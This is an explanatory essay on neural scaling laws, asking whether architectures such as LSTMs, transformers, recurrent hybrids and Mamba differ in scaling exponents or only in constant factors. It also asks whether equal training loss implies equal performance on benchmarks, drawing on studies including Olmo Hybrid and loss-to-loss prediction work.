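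All these losses are high. At 5.3 nats, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 200. The factor of 29 also probably relies on some extrapolation. On the published fit, an LSTM would need roughly $8\times10^{17}$ operations to reach 4.4 nats. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so by the usual estimate its training took only about $10^{17}$ operations.

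The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Its settings came mostly from work published in 2017, and its training passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from dependencies across the full 128-token sequence. The LSTM had only one layer, but a two-layer version did worse. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

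The extrapolations are fragile for the same reason. For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over LSTMs of 3,360 from all the improvements they considered. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measured losses at $10^{16}$ operations. The widening of the gap is more believable than the figure of 77, because other studies point the same way. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that LSTMs fell behind on later tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol in which transformers also had the steeper curve in speech modeling.

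By contrast, the differences within the transformer family are small. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-style transformer by undoing four later improvements: the activation function, the type and placement of normalization, the encoding of token positions and the learning-rate schedule. The old-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, and the modern one had 0.093. At a loss of 5.3 nats, the modern transformer's gain was only 1.33. The difference in exponents is larger than the fitting error, which is at most 0.001, but imperfect tuning could easily produce it. Even if the difference is real, a thousand times more compute would multiply the gain by only about 1.35.

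The improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them from a modern transformer one at a time, the efficiency losses multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but removing all four together gave a loss of only 1.33. An older component might work worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Multiplying the published gains of individual architectural improvements will therefore probably overestimate what architecture has contributed.

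Unequal exponents also mean that a gain can grow without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues assume, from earlier studies, that a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any budget. If companies train ever larger models of this kind, the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, while the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because budgets grow.

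The fits also provide evidence on the weakest claim, that different architectures have the same minimum loss. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted $E$ separately for each family, it was close to 1.9 for the LSTM and for both transformers. This agrees with the view that $E$ is a property of the data, but the evidence is limited because, by the fitted curve, even their best models had a loss of roughly 4 nats, well above $E$.

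### Olmo Hybrid

Recurrent layers have improved a lot since the LSTM. In the largest direct comparison, Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with seven billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers, the recurrent design that can solve the cup problem. They trained this model, Olmo Hybrid, on up to six trillion tokens. It reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. Each token took about the same compute to process, so the compute-equivalent gain was $1/0.65$, or about 1.5. Olmo Hybrid also needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

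The two training runs differed in more than architecture. Olmo Hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion, and a smoother learning-rate schedule. It also trained on a newer data mix, built for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, so better data could account for part of the gain. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends in a preliminary run on the old mix, but only for the early part of training.

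Their scaling study removes this problem. They trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet models on the same data with the same optimizer settings, at seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters and with five amounts of data for each size. They then fitted the loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

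Merrill and colleagues first fitted all five numbers freely and got a data exponent $\alpha_D$ of 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. The transformer's 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.30, so this fit can't distinguish the two. They then set every exponent to 0.22 and fitted again. The data coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the intervals didn't overlap. All else equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss, since $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx 1.8$.

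The fitted difference between architectures is in a coefficient partly because the method assumes equal exponents, which leaves only the coefficients and the floor to differ. The study shows that a constant factor describes the results well, but it doesn't rule out exponents that differ by a few percent.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the savings grow with scale, from 1.3 times fewer tokens at one billion parameters to 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The interval for the latter figure runs from 0.71 to 5.81, so it includes no saving at all. They project growing savings in compute too, and these can't come from a better exponent. With compute split optimally between parameters and tokens, the exponent for compute is

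$$\frac{\alpha_N\,\alpha_D}{\alpha_N+\alpha_D}$$

which in the free fit is 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid. The growth comes from the hybrid's lower floor, 1.60 nats against 1.65. But in the fit with fixed exponents the transformer has the lower floor, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid's apparent advantage there was an artifact. Taken literally, the fixed-exponent fit would have the transformer overtake the hybrid somewhere above $10^{24}$ operations.

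Neither projection is very reliable. The free fit predicts the loss of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to within 1.7%, which is impressive for a formula fitted to models of up to a billion parameters. But that error, about 0.03 nats, is as large as the difference in loss between the two seven-billion-parameter models.

### Small changes that may alter the exponent

Chen and colleagues looked for such small differences in exponents. They worked out the best model size, amount of data and training settings separately for each architecture, because poor choices at larger scales can make an architecture's exponent look worse than it is.

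Chen and colleagues' cleanest comparison involves a minor change to a transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. The total grows with depth, so each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction and ends up having little effect. Chen and colleagues divided the network into an opening, a middle and a closing block. Between blocks, they scaled the running total back to a standard size and added the opening block's output again. This left the number of parameters and operations unchanged. At $10^{20}$ operations, an ordinary transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute as the modified one to reach the same loss, and the factor grew with the compute budget.

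Making the network deeper partway through training helped more. At $10^{20}$ operations, the gain was 1.55 when the added passes through the middle block had their own weights and 1.36 when they reused the existing weights. This is as much a training method as an architecture, because the network's structure changes during the run.

For the version with separate weights, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times more compute than any run in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. The gain was 1.8 at that point, $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations, and they project 2.7 at $10^{25}$. If the floors are equal, this growth implies exponents that differ by only about 5%. The conventional wisdom would then be false, but someone who believed it would underestimate the gain at $10^{25}$ operations by a factor of only 1.5.

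The same model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, on a set of benchmarks, using about 20 times less compute. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer trained on the same data was only a factor of 1.8, so most of the saving must come from something else, and better training data is a likely source.

The gain also depends on how much data there is. Chen and colleagues trained some models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, a setting in which large models start to memorize. There, looping, which sends the text through the same block several times to add depth without adding parameters, matched the best ordinary transformer with 2.2 times less compute. When fresh data was plentiful, reusing weights alone did not improve the exponent. The result of comparing two architectures on the same dataset can therefore depend on the dataset's size.

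### Why the exponents might come from the data

Surprisingly, transformers with quite different parts have almost the same exponent. Several theories explain this by treating the exponent as a property of the data.

One argument starts from the patterns in a dataset, ranked by how much of the variation in the data each explains. (Formally, these amounts are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix.) In large collections of text and images they roughly follow a power law, so that pattern number $k$ explains an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$ for some positive number $s$. A model that has learned the first $K$ patterns leaves unexplained

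$$\sum_{k>K}k^{-(1+s)}\;\approx\;\frac{K^{-s}}{s}$$

If the number of patterns a model can hold is proportional to its size $N$, its loss falls as $N^{-s}$. Linear networks learn each pattern at a speed proportional to how much that pattern explains, so after $t$ training steps they have learned roughly $t^{1/(1+s)}$ patterns and the loss has fallen as $t^{-s/(1+s)}$. Architecture can change how many patterns fit in a given number of parameters, but this affects only the coefficient, while the exponent $s$ depends only on the data. Mathematicians can prove this for linear networks, but it is a conjecture that other networks learn in broadly the same way.

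Michaud and colleagues (2023) derive the same exponents in a different way with their quantization model. In this model, predicting text consists of many separate tasks, each of which a network has either learned or not. Task $k$ occurs with probability proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$, and the network learns it after seeing $T$ examples of it. After $D$ training tokens, the network has learned roughly the first $(D/T)^{1/(1+s)}$ tasks, and the loss falls as $D^{-s/(1+s)}$.

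Merrill and colleagues add architecture to this model. They suppose that an architecture can't properly express a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks and has to approximate them with something like a lookup table, which takes more parameters and more examples. They prove that $\varepsilon$ then changes the coefficients, and possibly the floor, but not the exponents. If the inexpressible tasks need ten times as many examples and the data exponent is 0.22, halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers $B$ by about 6%, which cuts the data needed by a factor of 1.3 at every scale. This would explain how being able to track cups could help a model predict ordinary web pages.

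Other theories use geometry. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) relate the error to the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which examples actually vary. A higher dimension slows learning by nearest-neighbor averaging in much the same way. Gundlach and colleagues also list Bahri and colleagues (2024) among those who attribute scaling mainly to the data.

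For text, Cagnetta and colleagues give the most concrete derivation:

1. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in any measured correlation has a size of about $P^{-1/2}$.
2. The correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\rho}$. It therefore stands out from the noise only up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\rho)}$, which limits how much context a model can learn to use.
3. As the context grows, the entropy of the next token approaches its lowest value as $n^{-\gamma}$.
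4. A model that makes good use of all the context within reach therefore has a loss that approaches the floor as $P^{-\gamma/(2\rho)}$.

Both $\gamma$ and $\rho$ describe the text, not the model. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts further back, with the power law that relates a word's frequency to its rank. Under explicit assumptions, it derives from that law a power law for how vocabulary grows with text length, then one for the entropy of long passages, and finally the scaling law itself. It leaves the numerical values of the exponents to future work.

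### Testing the theories

The results for transformers fit these theories well. Old-style and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the exponents of transformers and hybrids are so far indistinguishable. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ with three types of transformer and got consistent values.

The LSTM is the obvious counterexample. If the data alone fixed the exponent, an LSTM and a transformer trained on the same web pages would share it. Supporters of the data view can answer that step 4 of the derivation assumes the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. An LSTM that is slow to learn from distant tokens might not meet this condition, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect the same of shallow networks. This answer is reasonable, but it requires finding out which architectures do meet the condition.

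The quantization model has a similar gap. Its exponents stay fixed because Merrill and colleagues assume that rare tasks are no more likely to be inexpressible than common ones, and that all inexpressible tasks need the same number of examples. But a real architecture may be weaker on rarer tasks. Long-range patterns, for instance, could be both rarer and harder for an LSTM. If the number of examples needed for task $k$ grew as $k^{\delta}$, the data exponent would fall from $s/(1+s)$ to $s/(1+s+\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.5$, an exponent of 0.22 would fall to 0.16.

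One experiment by Merrill and colleagues also counts against their own explanation. Gated DeltaNet should be less expressive without the factor of 2 in its memory update, and in their tests it did much worse at tracking changes of state without it. Yet language models with and without the factor scaled almost identically. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may contradict the theory, and that some other property of Gated DeltaNet, such as more stable training, could explain the hybrid's advantage.

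Equal exponents among transformers don't show that the data are responsible, either. Liu and Gore would expect the same result from generic mechanisms that have little to do with the data. Besides the cube-root law for training time, they propose that loss is inversely proportional to a network's width, because the network packs many features into each layer, and to its depth, because the layers act like an average of many estimates. Separating the two explanations requires changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed. Cagnetta and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their predictions held on two datasets with different statistics, where $\gamma$ was 0.325 for simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. That favors the data view, at least for small models with limited data.

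### Architectures that didn't survive

Recent comparisons test transformers and hybrids that engineers kept after years of competition among architectures. Their similarity might therefore be due more to how engineers choose architectures than to how data shape learning.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, offer a partial check, because they included many designs that were never widely adopted. They trained over 100 models, with up to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. For each architecture, they fitted a straight line to performance against compute, where a steeper slope means a larger benefit from scale. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. Variants with small changes, such as different feed-forward layers, came close at 0.43 to 0.49. A convolutional model and the MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a simple mixing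 of positions, had slopes of 0.32. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, had a slope of 0.25.

Going from the "base" to the "large" size, which roughly triples the compute per forward pass, lowered the standard transformer's loss from 1.75 to 1.61 but the Performer's only from 2.23 to 2.16. The ranking would have been hard to guess in advance. ALBERT, which reuses one layer's weights throughout the network, scaled worst, with a slope of 0.08, while the Universal Transformer, which also reuses weights, had a slope of 0.50.

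These slopes are not the exponents in the formulas above, because Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, didn't look for the best split between model size and data, and didn't subtract a floor. They also warn that they scaled the largest of their mixture-of-experts models badly. Better recipes might make some of the weak designs competitive, but probably not all.

Defenders of the equal-compute version can reply that they meant only sensible architectures. This reply is fair as long as "sensible" doesn't just mean "scales like a transformer", which would make the claim true by definition. Cagnetta and colleagues state a better criterion, fast learning within the available context, which researchers can test separately.

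Researchers also select among architectures within a single study. Merrill and colleagues chose Gated DeltaNet for their large model after early experiments with several designs. In their later tests on text from math, code and question-answering tasks, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers beat the transformer at most sizes but did worse than it at one billion parameters. If they had tried only Mamba-2, they might well have concluded that the transformer scales better.

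Comparisons are also biased in favor of transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that other architectures might need as much effort. Some designs that appeared to fail may have been good but trained with the wrong settings.

Selection at small scale could even have removed architectures with better exponents. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.06 where the transformer has 0.05, but needs twice as much compute to match the loss a transformer reaches with $10^{18}$ operations. The ratio of its compute to the transformer's at equal loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$, where $C$ is the transformer's compute. The two designs would therefore need equal compute when $C$ is 64 times larger, and the new design would need only half as much when $C$ is about 4,000 times larger. A laboratory that screened new designs at $10^{18}$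 operations would have rejected it.

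## Does equal loss mean equal performance on other tasks?

Small transformers and state-space models trained on the same data perform about equally well on short benchmark questions when their losses are equal. They can differ much more on tasks that depend on one particular operation, such as copying a name from far back in the text. The similar benchmark performance is an experimental finding. No theorem guarantees it, because models with equal average loss could differ far more than researchers have usually found.

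### What the mathematics permits

Suppose two models each have a loss 0.05 nats above the floor. This excess is each model's average KL divergence from the true distribution, so it limits how far apart their predictions can be. A convenient measure of this gap is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no outcome has a positive probability in both.

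1. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between a model and the truth in any context is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.
2. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. Each model's average distance from the truth is therefore at most $\sqrt{0.05/2}\approx 0.158$.
3. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the two models is at most twice that, or about 0.32.

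The bound shrinks with the square root of the excess loss. Both models would have to come within 0.00005 nats of the floor to guarantee an average distance below 0.01. Real models are much further from the floor than that. The free scaling fits of Merrill and colleagues put it about 0.5 nats below the losses of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. At that excess, the bound is about 1, which is already the maximum distance between any two models.

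A bound on the average loss also only weakly constrains the loss on particular tokens. One model might have an excess of 0.05 nats on every token, which means it gives each correct token about 95% of the probability it should have. Another might predict 99% of tokens perfectly and have an excess of 5 nats on each of the rest. Since $e^5\approx 148$, it would give a probability of only 0.006 to a token that should have 0.9. If that 1% consisted of the answers to sums, the second model couldn't add, even though its average loss would equal the first model's.

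Benchmarks can expose such a gap because they contain a different mix of contexts from the training text. Let $\ell_c$ be a model's excess loss on contexts of kind $c$, $w_c$ the share of such contexts in the training text and $v_c$ their share in a benchmark. Then

$$\text{training excess}=\sum_c w_c\,\ell_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{benchmark excess}=\sum_c v_c\,\ell_c$$

Two models can have the same loss and perform very differently on other tasks. Equal loss means equal performance only if models of every architecture improve at everything in the same order, so that a model's loss is enough to tell how far it has progressed. Researchers can test this with loss-to-loss curves.

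### Why two losses follow one curve

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how a model's loss on its training data relates to its loss on other data. Suppose that, as compute $C$ grows, the first loss follows $L_x=E_x+aC^{-\alpha}$ and the second follows $L_y=E_y+bC^{-\beta}$. Solving the first equation for $C$ and substituting into the second gives

$$L_y = E_y + K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta}{\alpha},\quad K=b\,a^{-\beta/\alpha}$$

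Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a shifted power law relates a model's training loss to its loss on other tasks. For models trained on English and tested on code, the exponent $\kappa$ was above 1, so each further improvement in English brought a smaller improvement in code. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, $\kappa$ was below 1, so each further cut in training loss helped more than the last. They suggest that the skills for such questions may lie in the "tail" of the training data, which models learn late. They list the effect of architecture among their open questions.

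The formula shows that the equal-loss version of the claim requires an architecture's compute advantage to be about the same factor on every task. Suppose architecture B needs ten times as much compute as A to reach any given loss, on both datasets. Then $a$ grows by a factor of $10^{\alpha}$ and $b$ by $10^{\beta}$, and the two factors cancel in $K$. B follows the same curve as A but needs more compute to reach each point. If B instead needs ten times the compute on the training text and twenty times on the test, $K$ changes by a factor of $2^{\beta}$ and B follows a different curve.

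### Changing the data and changing the architecture

The best evidence for this comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models, with about 60 to 420 million parameters, on three collections of text: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (general web pages) and The Pile (more varied sources, in a version without copyrighted material). They also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters. In all, they analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on held-out text and on the correct answers to nine sets of test questions.

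The shifted power law fitted well except for some models early in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time and used the area between the old and new curves to calculate the average gap over the range they used. The gap was 0.11 bits per byte when they changed the training data and 0.01 when they changed the architecture. It was even smaller when they changed the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. (They measured loss per byte because a model with longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions, so comparing losses per token would be misleading.) Changing model size, context length or optimizer settings also moved the curve by about 0.01, so architecture had no more effect than settings that few people expect to matter. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token.

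They also compared individual models of about 420 million parameters, each after roughly eight billion tokens of training. These are some of the losses:

| Training data | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
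| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

The four models trained on The Pile or C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text. Yet the Llama trained on C4 is 0.31 nats better than the one trained on The Pile at HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts the continuation of an everyday situation, and 0.87 nats worse at MMLU's exam questions. Architecture makes a difference of at most 0.03 nats on HellaSwag. We can therefore infer a lot about models' relative performance on other tasks from equal loss on neutral text if they were trained on the same data, but little if they weren't.

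But the agreement between architectures is less exact on single tasks than on the average. When both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 nats lower than Llama's, a factor of about 1.6 in probability, although their losses on FineWeb-Edu text are equal. In a smaller pair of models, Mamba's loss is 0.36 nats lower, so the difference probably isn't pure chance. With The Pile and C4, sometimes Mamba has the lower loss and sometimes Llama does. Mamba might learn something from educational pages faster than Llama does, or ARC-Easy losses might vary a lot between runs. Six pairs of models are too few to tell.

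### What the curves leave open

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that engineers can choose an architecture for its efficiency alone. Their evidence doesn't stretch that far.

Two models can have the same loss but different accuracy, because the study measured loss only on the correct answers, while accuracy also depends on the wrong ones. Suppose both models give the correct option a probability of 0.30, but the most likely wrong option gets 0.25 in the first model and 0.35 in the second. The first model then answers correctly and the second does not. One of the study's Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though its loss followed the power law as well there as elsewhere.

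The range of models is also limited. The largest model they trained has 420 million parameters, and the largest public Mamba they included has 2.8 billion. Their test of context length stopped at 3,076 tokens, a few pages of text. Llama and GPT are both transformers, so the comparison with Mamba covers only two families, with no hybrids, LSTMs or mixture-of-experts models. They nonetheless argue that Llama, GPT and Mamba represent the dominant designs, so other architectures are unlikely to behave differently.

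Some public transformers with 1.7 billion parameters were an exception, lying clearly off the curves of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, which means using the same weights to read tokens in and to score them at the output, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a minor design choice within the transformer family affects the curve more than replacing attention with recurrence does. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found that gradually deepening a network during training, starting from a smaller network's layers, markedly changes how loss translates into accuracy. Chen and colleagues' most efficient models also gained depth partway through training, so their accuracy may differ from that of other models with the same loss.

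### Olmo Hybrid's exam scores

Merrill and colleagues found a discrepancy at a much larger scale. Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score, which means Olmo 3 needed 1.5 times as many tokens for the loss and almost twice as many for the MMLU score.

Olmo 3 trained on six trillion tokens. The hybrid matched its final MMLU score after about 3.1 trillion tokens and its final loss after about 3.9 trillion. Between those points, the hybrid had a higher loss than the finished Olmo 3 but an equal or better MMLU score, so the relationship between loss and MMLU differs between the two models.

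The fixed-exponent scaling fit implies that those extra 0.8 trillion tokens lowered the hybrid's loss by only about 0.008 nats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would probably have counted so small a shift as no effect, so the two findings don't conflict. But at this stage of training, lowering loss by 0.008 nats takes a lot of compute, and a difference that looks negligible on a loss-to-loss plot can match the effect of training on a quarter more data.

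Architecture may not be the cause, either. Olmo Hybrid trained on a newer mix of data than Olmo 3, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the data moves these curves. If the new mix contained more text that helps with exam questions, a transformer trained on it would also have gained more on MMLU than on web text. The controlled runs, in which both architectures had the same data, stop at one billion parameters, and Merrill and colleagues report their losses, not exam accuracies.

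After the main training run, Olmo Hybrid had a lower loss than Olmo 3 (2.14 nats against 2.17), but its scores on other tasks were mixed. It did better on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU (35.7 against 31.2). It did worse on programming (17.1 against 19.6), on questions that require a written answer (66.8 against 68.5), and on a set of programming problems that the team had kept aside (2.9 against 6.3).

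Merrill and colleagues then trained each model further on smaller amounts of selected data, a stage called mid-training. The hybrid caught up on the held-out programming problems and moved slightly ahead on both of the broader measures. Its earlier deficits are therefore hard to attribute to a fixed architectural weakness in programming.

### Same predictions, different features

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that models can differ in how well they perform on other tasks even when they are all close to the lowest possible loss. They generated artificial text from three known sources, including a random grammar, so that they could calculate the true probabilities and therefore the lowest possible loss. They trained models to guess masked words until the loss was very close to that minimum. To test what a model had learned, they froze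 it and trained a linear classifier on its internal features. For the grammar, the classifier had to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure.

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a transformer with 235 million parameters, one normally and one with an extra objective designed to spoil its features. Their losses were almost the same, at 3.204 and 3.206 nats, and close to the lowest possible loss of 3.196. But on one of the tasks, the classifier got 89.9% right with the normal model and 83.1% with the other. A lookup table that stored the true probabilities had a perfect loss and scored only 71.2%. Longer training and larger models also improved the features after the loss had stopped falling. At nearly equal loss, larger models gained 6.9 points on the grammar data and 2.0 on more realistic text written by another language model.

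Liu and colleagues explain these results by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Even at the lowest possible loss, training on random batches of text keeps shifting the weights, because no model can predict the text perfectly. They prove, under some assumptions, that this shifting slowly moves the weights toward flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter models also had better features, and the spoiled transformer was less than half as flat as the ordinary one.

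This is weaker evidence against the equal-loss version of the claim than it may seem. At the lowest possible loss, all the models make the same predictions on ordinary text, so someone who used them only to predict masked words would notice no difference. The differences appear when someone builds on the models' internal features. The experiments also varied training and model size, but used only one architecture family for each dataset.

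Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no effect of model size at equal loss, but they measured predictions, and their models were still far from the lowest achievable loss. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of architectures. In a different study from the scaling one described earlier, Tay and colleagues found that a narrow, deep transformer did better than a wide, shallow one with the same loss. Zhang and colleagues found that ALBERT handled unfamiliar cases of an artificial reasoning task better than BERT, a similar model that doesn't reuse its layers.

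This matters to companies because they train their models further before selling them. Merrill and colleagues applied part of Olmo 3's later training recipe to Olmo Hybrid. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid was 5.6 points ahead of Olmo 3 on MMLU but 3.4 points behind on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. After two further stages, the hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME, compared with 23.5 for Olmo 3.

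The recipe had been designed for Olmo 3, however, and the hybrid was unusually sensitive to how the software ran it. Some standard speed optimizations made its scores drop sharply, probably because rounding errors build up as a recurrent layer updates its memory. The lower scores may therefore be due more to unfinished engineering than to limits on what the architecture can learn.

### Recall and copying

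Unlike attention, recurrent models have a limited memory (see the section on unlimited data). According to Merrill and colleagues, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) showed that recurrent models have trouble copying text from the context. Merrill and colleagues also cite Arora and colleagues, who argue that recall from the context accounts for most of the difference in loss between modern recurrent models and transformers.

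If purely recurrent models are worse than transformers at recalling earlier text, one with the same average loss as a transformer must be better at something else. Suppose that 5% of tokens repeat something from earlier in the text, and that the recurrent model's loss is 1 nat higher on each of them. To have the same average loss, its loss on the other 95% must be about 0.053 nats lower per token. It would then be slightly better at predicting most tokens but clearly worse at recalling earlier text.

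Merrill and colleagues tested recall directly by training small models on short programs. Each program stored a list of bits and then looked one up, and the model had to give its value. The transformer was almost always right, and the hybrid made no mistakes. The recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet, got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. Even a small memory matrix can hold far more than 128 bits, so the model probably failed to learn a reliable way to store and retrieve them.

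In another task, the program repeatedly reassigned a few variables, and the model then had to give the value of one. The recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect, but the transformer got worse quickly as the number of reassignments grew. Removing the factor of 2 from the memory update cut the hybrid's accuracy to 36% after 128 reassignments, where guessing would give about 20%. Yet as language models with one billion parameters, hybrids with and without the factor had average losses of 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte on a suite of mathematics, programming and general questions. So two architectures can have nearly equal losses on ordinary tests and still differ greatly in what they can learn. But the small models had trained specifically on these programs, so we can't conclude that the language models differ in the same way.

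Released models show a similar pattern. Falcon Mamba, which is purely recurrent, and Olmo 3 both have about seven billion parameters and trained on about six trillion tokens. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, Falcon Mamba did better than Olmo 3 on HellaSwag (81.9 against 77.7) and on Jeopardy trivia (67.1 against 60.3). It did far worse on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage (75.9 against 93.6), and on DROP, which requires counting or calculating with facts from a passage (41.6 against 71.5). LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fits the pattern less neatly, because Falcon Mamba was well ahead. The two models had different training data and we don't know that their losses were equal, so this comparison is only supporting evidence for the controlled ones.

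The gap between Falcon Mamba and Olmo 3 widens as texts get longer. On RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts, Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 at about 4,000 tokens and 4.7 at 32,000, while Olmo 3 scored 94.9 and 78.3.

A few attention layers seem to be enough to fix this. When Merrill and colleagues extended both models to long texts by the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). The hybrid's score at 64,000 tokens rose to 85.0 when they instead removed the explicit encoding of token positions after mid-training, on the theory that recurrent layers keep track of order anyway. This change made almost no difference at 4,000 tokens, so a test on short texts would not have shown the improvement.

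### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so it can have many more parameters than an ordinary, dense model with the same compute per token. The extra parameters give it more room to store facts, since each fact is needed for only some tokens, but they don't let it do more calculation on any one token. It is therefore plausible that a mixture-of-experts model would know more than a dense model with the same loss but reason less well.

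Two models can have the same average loss but differ in which tokens they predict well. Suppose that 10% of tokens depend on stored facts and 1% on several steps of reasoning. If a mixture-of-experts model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than a dense model's on the first group, 1 nat higher on the second, and equal on the rest, their average losses are the same.

Released models give only mixed support. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, uses three billion of them for each token, and combines recurrent and attention layers in the same three-to-one ratio as Olmo Hybrid. Both trained on about six trillion tokens. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, Kimi Linear scored higher on Jeopardy trivia (77.1 against 64.0), as the argument predicts. But it also scored higher in mathematics (68.5 against 55.1), where the argument predicts no advantage. The two models had different training data, which could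 easily produce differences of this size. To settle the question, researchers would need to train dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text to the same loss.

### Which skills follow the loss

The quantization model from the previous section, in which a network learns many small tasks in order of frequency, helps explain why most tests show agreement and a few don't. If every architecture needs the same number of examples for each task, they all learn the tasks in the same order, so two models with the same loss have learned the same tasks and do equally well on every benchmark.

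Suppose, as Merrill and colleagues do, that an architecture can't properly express some tasks and needs ten times as many examples to learn them. With a data exponent of 0.22, the number of tasks learned grows as the 0.78th power of the amount of data. Since $10^{-0.78}\approx 0.17$, a model that has learned the ordinary tasks down to number one million by frequency has learned the inexpressible ones only down to about number 170,000. If a tenth of all tasks are inexpressible, the ones it has missed among the first million make up only about 0.1% of tokens. Another model could lack a different 0.1% and have exactly the same loss. A broad benchmark would hardly distinguish the two, but one that tested only the tasks the first model lacks would show a large gap.

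This fits the evidence fairly well. Transformers and Mamba models agree to within 0.03 nats on HellaSwag, which needs general familiarity with how events and sentences continue. Both architectures learn this from huge numbers of examples. Looking up an entry in a long list and following many reassignments each depend on one operation that some architecture performs badly, so performance on those tasks should depend on both loss and architecture.

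A task's length is a practical sign of which kind it is. Any of these architectures can recall one name from a sentence or follow two reassignments. But a recurrent model runs short of usable memory as the list to recall gets longer, and a transformer runs short of sequential steps as the chain of updates gets longer. Most of the questions that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used are too short to reach either limit.

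Data can shift these limits. A transformer that writes down each intermediate value, as in Malach's construction, does not have to follow the whole chain at once. Whether two models with equal loss perform differently on a long task therefore also depends on whether they learned from their training text to write out the steps.

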